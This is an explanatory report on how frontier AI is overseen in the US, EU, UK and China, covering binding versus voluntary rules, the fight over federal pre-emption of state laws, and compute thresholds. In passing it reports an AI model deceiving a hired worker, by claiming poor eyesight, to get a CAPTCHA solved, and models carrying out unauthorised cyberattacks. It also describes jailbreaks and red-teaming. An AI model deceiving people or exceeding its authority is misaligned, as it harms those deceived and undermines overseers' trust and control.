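# How the Strength of National Regulation Shapes Oversight of Frontier AI

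## What oversight of frontier AI involves and how to judge a national regime

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build these models, and a single model may write software, draft contracts and search a computer network for weaknesses. Oversight means that people outside a developer's chain of command learn what a model can do, check how the developer handles the risks, and can require changes. These people usually work for a government, though auditors and outside researchers do part of the work.

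Two years ago most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. By December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models were solving long problems on their own, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Governments have reacted very differently. The European Union and China have binding rules, Britain tests models by agreement with the companies, and the United States combines voluntary federal arrangements with binding state laws. Comparing statutes is not enough to establish which of them actually oversees frontier development, and it helps to know first how a model gets from the training run to the public.

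### From training to release

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all of this training, measured in FLOP. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP, for example, takes a hundred million billion billion operations.

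Several laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, because a developer can measure it, knows it before training starts, and cannot reach a high figure without expensive hardware. But compute is a weak indicator of danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes it as a screen and notes that a developer can structure its training to stay under the threshold, and that further training can change what a model can do while adding little to the total.

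Once a model works, the developer's staff start to use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version is often more powerful than the public one. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Some of this work goes into building the next model, so decisions that nobody outside the company can see affect the models the public gets a year later.

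Release, or external deployment, often happens in steps, first to a few trusted customers and then to everyone. While the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can still restrict, alter or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, as with an open-weight model, anyone can run and alter them, and they cannot be recalled.

An outsider can step in at each of these points, with different tools and different handicaps.

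| Point in a model's life | What an outsider can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Require notice of large training runs; limit the inputs or the pace | Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do |
| Internal use | Place evaluators inside the company; require reports on risks and incidents | Outsiders see almost nothing unless the company or an employee tells them |
| Before release | Test the model; attach conditions; refuse permission | Short test windows; tests cover one version of a model that keeps changing |
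| After release | Collect incident reports; order a withdrawal; impose fines | The harm may already have happened; open weights are beyond recall |

Most existing rules apply once a model is released. Kwon and Casper attribute this to habits from product regulation, where a product is developed before it is sold and the risk comes from the buyer's use of it. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with drugs, where companies must submit trial protocols before and during testing. They also note that a model can drift from experiment to everyday reliance inside a company without a distinct moment of deployment. A duty that begins at deployment then has no clear starting date, a problem that better drafting may not fix.

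Some American legislators now want oversight to cover the earlier stages. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let a federal agency require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow. Congress has not passed it, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

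### How outsiders learn what a model can do

Overseers get most of their information from tests and documents. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon. An evaluator might give the model access to a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets towards taking control.

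Red-teaming is less structured than an evaluation. People play the attacker and try to make the model misbehave, for example by looking for wording that gets past its refusals (a jailbreak). OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe its GPT-4 model this way before releasing it in March 2023. Unlike an evaluation, which produces a score that testers can compare across models, red-teaming produces a list of weaknesses. A short list is weak evidence of safety because a different tester with more time might have found more.

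A safety framework is a developer's published plan stating which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was an early example. It required stricter security and limits on use as capabilities increased. A system card is the report a developer issues with a particular model, giving its test results and known faults. The GPT-4 system card describes a trial in which the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

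An outsider can compare what a company promised in its framework with the findings in its card. But the company writes both, so their value to an overseer depends on whether a law requires them, whether false statements have consequences, and whether anyone independent has seen the underlying data.

### Five regimes

**The US federal government.** Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that no single federal law governs the development or use of AI. The main instruments are Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of models before release, and an accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Neither legally binds developers. The National Security Agency helps decide which models the review covers, and the testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).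 CAISI's website now calls it the NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* because the White House has told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The stated policy is deregulatory, meaning that the government removes, avoids or blocks binding duties. The executive order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

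In the United States, binding duties on frontier AI developers come from state legislatures. Tam's *United States* lists California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the law. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services is in charge of the law.

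The EU AI Act is a binding statute that applies directly in every member state. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice sets out in detail how developers can meet these duties, which apply whether or not they sign it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Britain has no statute on frontier AI, so a developer that declined to give the institute access would not be breaking the law.

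**China.** Since 2023, binding measures on generative AI have required providers of public AI services to go through filing, in which the authorities assess and register a service before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, runs the process. China's regime is enforcement-led, acting mainly through inspections, campaigns, orders and removals under broadly worded rules. Enforcement grew heavier in 2026, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

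### Why strength is not a single scale

Ranking these regimes from strict to lax would be misleading, because a regime can be strong in one respect and very weak in another.

The first question in judging a national regime is whether its duties are binding. A binding rule is a legal duty with a legal consequence for breach. A voluntary arrangement is a commitment or access agreement that a developer may decline or leave without legal penalty. On 3 December 2026, the companies in the White House accord agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No law penalizes a company that fails to do so.

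In practice the line is less clear. In June 2026, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to users the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, titled an article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That is a plausible reading of how companies behave in such episodes, because a firm that needs an administration's goodwill may treat a request as an order. But informal pressure is a poor substitute for law, because outsiders cannot check what officials asked for, a company has no clear decision to appeal, and the pressure can end when the officials change.

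A national regime can also be judged by which risks its rules address. Content enforcement is action against what an AI service says or produces, such as banned political material, false information or missing labels. A regulator can enforce content rules vigorously without knowing whether the model behind the service could break into a power company's network. Like China's approach, US Executive Order 14409 is narrow. It deals mainly with cybersecurity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets it as part of a shift away from an earlier federal concern with whether AI systems act in line with human values.

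Which developers a rule covers matters as much as what it requires. A demanding rule has no effect on a developer that falls outside it, whether because the threshold is too high, the company is in another jurisdiction, or participation is optional. Outsiders cannot tell which models the federal review covers. As of October 2026, the administration had not published the framework governing the review, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage among the unanswered questions.

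The state may see anything from a company's published summary to the model itself, with its code and training data. A regulator with a legal right to demand the fuller material may still not use it. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator needs facts about the compute, capabilities and uses of a company's internal system to know whether the law covers it, but often cannot compel the company to provide those facts until it has established that the law applies. Registration solves part of this problem. New York will require large developers to identify themselves, though they need not list the systems they run in-house.

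A power to stop a model can also fail to cover models that a company never releases. Kwon and Casper examine a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would require every developer of advanced AI to hand over material on request but would prohibit only non-compliant release. A company that kept its strongest system in-house could withhold that material for years with little chance of being caught.

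Finally, oversight needs people to carry it out. In March, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed the centre's five areas of focus, which included spreading American AI through the economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Enforcement was not among them, which is unsurprising because the centre has no rules to enforce. In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The report leaves open whether the move might bring testing closer to the people who make decisions or strip a small technical body of its leadership.

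The US federal government's actions in June 2026 are the clearest example of a regime having some of these parts without others. On 2 June the President signed the order making review of new models voluntary. Ten days later, after concerns that users could jailbreak Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government directed the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not verify users' nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, except that non-US organisations still could not use Mythos 5. A regime with almost no standing duties had thus caused two leading models to be withdrawn at once, which few governments with more extensive rules have done.

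It did so with little information. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed a report from Amazon and rested on no formal tests or agreed threshold for danger. Transformer has a strong view of its own, but the weakness it identifies follows from the regime's design. A government that does not routinely receive test results will tend to use its emergency powers in response to whatever tips it receives.

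### Questions to put to any regime

Someone faced with a new statute, accord or announcement can get a long way by asking these questions of it.

1. Who has the authority to make the rules, and can another level of government cancel them?
2. Which models and developers do the rules cover, who draws the line, and can outsiders see where it runs?
3. What must developers disclose, and does anyone independent check that it is true?
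4. Who tests a model before release, for which dangers and with what access, and may the developer refuse?
5. Where the state approves a service before launch, is it examining what the model can do or only what the service says?
6. How would the authorities learn of a serious incident, including one involving a model that the public has never used?
7. Who can stop or withdraw a model, on what legal ground, and how quickly?
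8. What does a breach cost the developer, and does the enforcing body have the staff and the will to impose that cost?
9. Do the rules affect developers and regulators in other countries, and do foreign rules fill any of the gaps at home?
10. If every developer obeyed every rule, which dangers would still go unseen or unchecked?

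## Deciding who may regulate in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the US government what they were building. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the federal government has created no comparable duty since. Several states have written their own laws instead, and much of the debate in Washington has been about whether states may do so.

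### The reporting duty that Trump revoked

Executive Order 14110 applied to companies training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological data. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report that too.

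A president cannot normally make private companies hand over information just because it would be useful. For that authority, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president steer industrial production for national defence and collect information from businesses about the country's industrial capacity. Critics objected that Congress had wartime supplies in mind, not software tests, and no court settled whether they were right.

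The duty was modest. Commerce could demand test results but could not refuse a release, and Biden set no standard that a model had to meet. The department began demanding information from developers in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which it had not finalised when Trump took office. With the revocation, the government lost a source of information but no licensing power, since it had none. Trump could end the duty on his own because Congress had never written it into law. The Defense Production Act remains in force, and a later president could try to use it to impose the same duty.

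### Trying to stop the states

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many dealt with subjects unrelated to frontier models, such as deepfakes or hiring software.

House Republicans responded by putting a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an open letter from state lawmakers, quotes the provision, which would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. This would have covered both a frontier safety law and a rule about software that screens job applicants, and the bill offered no federal rules to replace them. The letter was signed by 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and an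 independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The tally probably overstates how firmly senators oppose pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

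Supporters of pre-emption tried again that November through the annual defence bill. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged congressional leaders to refuse, and also opposed a presidential order, then under discussion, that would threaten states' federal funding. Congress left pre-emption out of the bill, but Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025.

Executive Order 14365 has two main tools. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal programme of broadband grants. This is the money a state has left after paying for the networks themselves. The condition doesn't affect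 whether a state's law is valid, but a state that keeps an "onerous" law loses the money, which is a small loss if it has little left over.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is on firm ground here. The reasoning goes like this:

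1. Article VI of the Constitution gives three things priority over state law: the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties. Executive orders are not on the list.
2. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind anyone else only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or a statute gives him. Biden's order leaned on the Defense Production Act for exactly this reason.
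3. Congress can displace state law by statute. It can do so expressly, or by implication where nobody could obey both laws, where the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or where Congress has taken over the whole field. It can also authorise an agency to issue regulations that displace state law. Every one of these routes starts with a statute.
4. Congress has passed no statute governing frontier AI development, and none that lets the president set state AI laws aside. There is no federal rule on the subject for a state law to conflict with, and the president cannot supply one by order.

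The Supreme Court decided a similar question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, so that the United States would comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's rules of procedure, even though presidents have unusually wide powers in foreign affairs.

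A president can send lawyers to challenge state laws in court, using an argument that would exist without the order. One obvious argument rests on the Commerce Clause, which courts read as forbidding states to discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly. But the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. After that case, a state AI law does not fail merely because companies elsewhere have to change how they work.

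### Colorado, the FTC and a letter to Utah

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was an early target. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier safety, but it was among the broadest state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. The department wanted a judgment that Colorado could not enforce the Act, and a win would also have been a warning to other states.

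On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement Act that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits don't fully explain the change, because Polis had voiced doubts about the original Act when he signed it and legislators had already postponed it. Still, the administration got much of what it wanted, though without a ruling it has no precedent to use against California or New York.

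The Federal Trade Commission tried a different approach, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Trump had asked for a statement of this kind in Executive Order 14365. The theory is that a state that forces a developer to alter a model's truthful answers is requiring a deceptive business practice, which the Federal Trade Commission Act bans.

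This argument is stronger than the order alone because it rests on a statute. But a policy statement is only the commission's reading of the statute, and judges can reject it. EPIC told the commission in July that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The argument also has little bearing on frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident does not change what a model tells its users. The statement's most likely uses are to support companies' arguments in court and to give nervous legislators a reason to wait.

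Informal pressure may have achieved more than either. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, a bill covering developers that train models above 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Nobody can say how the senators would have voted without the letter, but such a letter takes little effort to send and leaves nothing for a court to review.

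The White House has also asked Congress to pass the missing statute. A legislative framework it published on 20 March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt at a statute was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois,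 and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

Opposition came from both parties. The Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) describes a letter from legislators in 42 states that Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, organised with an Ohio Republican. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, whose cooperation Trahan might have expected, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

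Obernolte and Trahan came back on 23 July with something much shorter, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its section 9 would close three areas to the states:

- **Risk transparency:** what a developer must disclose about its handling of catastrophic risks, including test methods and results.
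- **Outside auditing:** any assessment or certification, by someone other than the developer, of how the developer handles those risks.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to a government body of events such as the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over a model.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In the three areas closed to them, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers". They would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and control over their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and could sue for breaches of the federal duties, but a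 federal suit over the same breach would pause theirs.

The bill is much narrower than the June draft, but its ban on state laws has no end date, while the June draft's ban would have expired after three years.

Some of the drafting is loose; for example, the bill does not define "new". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but an ordinary reader could take "new" to mean duties that a state adds later. A court would have to decide which reading applies.

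The definition of "developer" causes a more serious problem. In section 9 it covers almost anyone who builds or trains an AI model, including companies far below the federal threshold. A state could not require such a company to undergo a catastrophic-risk audit, and the federal government would not require one either. There would also be a gap before any audit requirement applied, because the federal duty would not begin until at least a year after enactment, but the bill does not delay the ban on state laws.

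On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does and override weaker ones. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on.

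To compare the versions, suppose a state requires every developer of a model above 10^26 operations to hire an outside auditor twice a year to check whether the company is following its published safety plan. Assume also that the redraft keeps the July bill's audit rules. The thresholds in the table are based on revenue and AI spending over three years.

| Developer | Federal duty | State audit under the July bill | State audit under a floor |
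|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending below $1 billion | No audit | Falls | Stands, because there is no federal audit to compare it with |
| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its plan | Falls | Probably stands, because it is more frequent |
| Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same yearly audit, plus an assessment at least every six months of whether the company's safeguards are adequate | Falls | Unclear |

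The last case is hard because the state auditor would check compliance more often, while the federal assessor would go further and judge whether the plan is any good. Reasonable people could disagree about which protects the public more. The answer would also depend heavily on whether a court compared the two laws clause by clause or as a whole. If it compared them as a whole, a state with strict audits and weak incident reporting might lose both. The redraft would therefore move part of the fight over pre-emption from Congress to the courts, unless the full text names someone else to make the comparison.

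Like some Democrats, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed floor pre-emption. The draft she released in March would displace state law only where it conflicts with the federal act, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026).

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. From January they will run the committees and decide which bills get a vote. H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress, and Trahan can introduce the new version without Obernolte. A broad moratorium like the one in 2025 now has very little chance of passing.

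Passing a law would be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats would have to find four Republicans. Trump could also veto the bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The White House wants a national standard that reduces the burden on developers, and a federal minimum standard that leaves California's law in place would hardly do that. Democrats also have not agreed on how to organise the work. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take over work that belongs to their committees.

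Democrats also gained power in the states. They now hold 30 governorships, gained full control of six more state governments, and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may therefore pass AI laws, and more attorneys general may be willing to defend those laws against the federal task force.

No court has ruled on the task force's arguments or the FTC's theory. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, EPIC's Butler did not expect a federal AI bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

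### The case for light and uniform rules

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it nationwide, so it cannot follow different training rules for different states. The state with the strictest rule on training or testing therefore sets the rule for the whole country, and voters in the other 49 states have no say in it. This is a reasonable argument for having Congress decide the matter, whatever the merits of the particular rules.

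State rules can also conflict. At the December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, said that some online safety laws require a service to verify users' ages but restrict its ability to collect or keep the personal information it would use to do so. States may also define AI products differently, so a company first has to work out which laws apply to it. Small companies need much the same legal analysis as large ones but have far less money to pay for it, and Schruers expects some to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

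Another concern is competition with China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The strongest form of this worry is about safety as well as trade. If American rules slow only American developers, the most capable models may come from companies that no American regulator can reach.

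In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate holds only if state laws are noticeably slowing adoption, pre-emption would remove that drag, faster adoption would make businesses more productive, and the gains would become taxable income. If state laws barely affect adoption, almost all of the savings disappear. Broadband Breakfast points out that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own and that no independent estimate supports them.

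The estimate also covers much more than the FRONTIER Act would change. The $600 billion is for removing every state AI law, but the bill would only stop states from imposing disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers in connection with catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, and adoption depends on those businesses. Even if the estimate is right, very little of the $600 billion could come from blocking these three kinds of duties.

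The small-firm argument has the same weakness. A start-up that sells hiring software had good reason to worry about Colorado's original Act, but it has almost nothing to fear from a law about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because it can't afford to train one. The heaviest duties in Fiefia's bill applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year.

### How state legislators and EPIC reply

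The states' main reply is that they have acted while Congress has not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress something to copy. He objected to the June draft because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A state that discovered a new danger in the first year would have had to wait until the end of the third to act on it.

The 203 legislators who wrote to Congress in June also worried about how companies would use a ban on state rules about "development". They predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". A company can argue that nearly any duty concerning a model's behaviour is a duty about how to build it. The savings clauses in the July bill only partly address this worry. A state may regulate businesses that use AI only if it imposes no substantive obligation on developers over training,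 evaluation or release, and companies will dispute what counts as such an obligation.

EPIC accepts that a national law could bring consistency. Butler thinks Congress should match the strongest protections any state has adopted. Stricter state laws would then add little, and ordinary conflict pre-emption could deal with direct clashes between state and federal rules. More than 130 organisations similarly requested "a strong federal floor" on which states can build, in a letter quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026).

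Conflict pre-emption only partly answers Schruers's complaint, because it settles disputes between a state and the federal government but not between two states. Under a floor, California and New York could each go beyond the federal rules in different directions, and a developer would have to satisfy both. This would matter less if Congress set a high floor, because few states would bother to exceed it.

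The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than their rhetoric suggests. Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Schruers told the same audience that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". They still disagree about what states may do in the meantime. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a state senate primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

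## Deciding which models and developers are covered

The California, New York and Illinois laws, and the federal bill that would override them, all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's revoked order. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, so the same model can face heavy duties in the EU and none in California. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and China's rules depend on the kind of service a company offers the public.

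### The tests in the legal texts

The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indicator, and a model trained with ten times as much compute would not count as general-purpose if it could only transcribe speech. Developers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data.

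Heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this class once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest this by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The duties still apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

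California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Illinois uses the same two tests, and New York adopted them when it amended its RAISE Act. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. This excludes very few developers, because making a model accessible to New Yorkers is enough to be covered.

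The FRONTIER Act looks at AI spending as well as revenue.

Executive Order 14409 requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, to decide how well a model must do on classified cyber tests to count as a "covered frontier model". The order itself sets no numerical threshold.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing if a service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2018 rules apply this phrase to forums, chat groups, livestreams and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a way to express opinions or could move people to act together. A popular chatbot easily meets this definition, but a powerful model that only designs proteins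 for one laboratory does not, however much compute was used to train it.

### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

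The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models instead send each token through a small share of their parameters, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

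6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU's higher threshold.

The table also includes two hypothetical dense models. One has 100 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The other has 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table assumes that the developers offer all three models in the EU and the three American states.

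| Regime | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | 100 billion parameters (2.4 × 10^25) | 400 billion parameters (1.2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lighter duties, unless the Commission designates it | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Covered; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending |
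| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on a secret test | Depends on a secret test | Depends on a secret test |
| China | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

Even the EU's lighter duties do not yet apply to DeepSeek-V3. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

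The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. A few such cases would do little harm. A bigger problem is that companies with closed models often publish neither N nor D, so outsiders do not know whether a particular model is above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered.

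### How well compute tracks capability

Compute predicts capability well when developers use similar methods. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Within a family of models built in the same way, benchmark performance rose predictably with training compute. But some families were much more capable than others for the same amount of compute.

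Developers also get more efficient over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate has held since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a developer could now match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at that time using less than a tenth of the compute. This estimate is rough, because the plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months and the study measured how well models predict text, not how well they attack networks.

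More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, even within a single company. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, because it put more effort into the later stages of training.

A fixed threshold can miss a small model that has become dangerous, and it can catch more ordinary models as compute gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models are above 10^26 today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU can adjust for both problems because the Commission can raise or lower its thresholds, although the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026.

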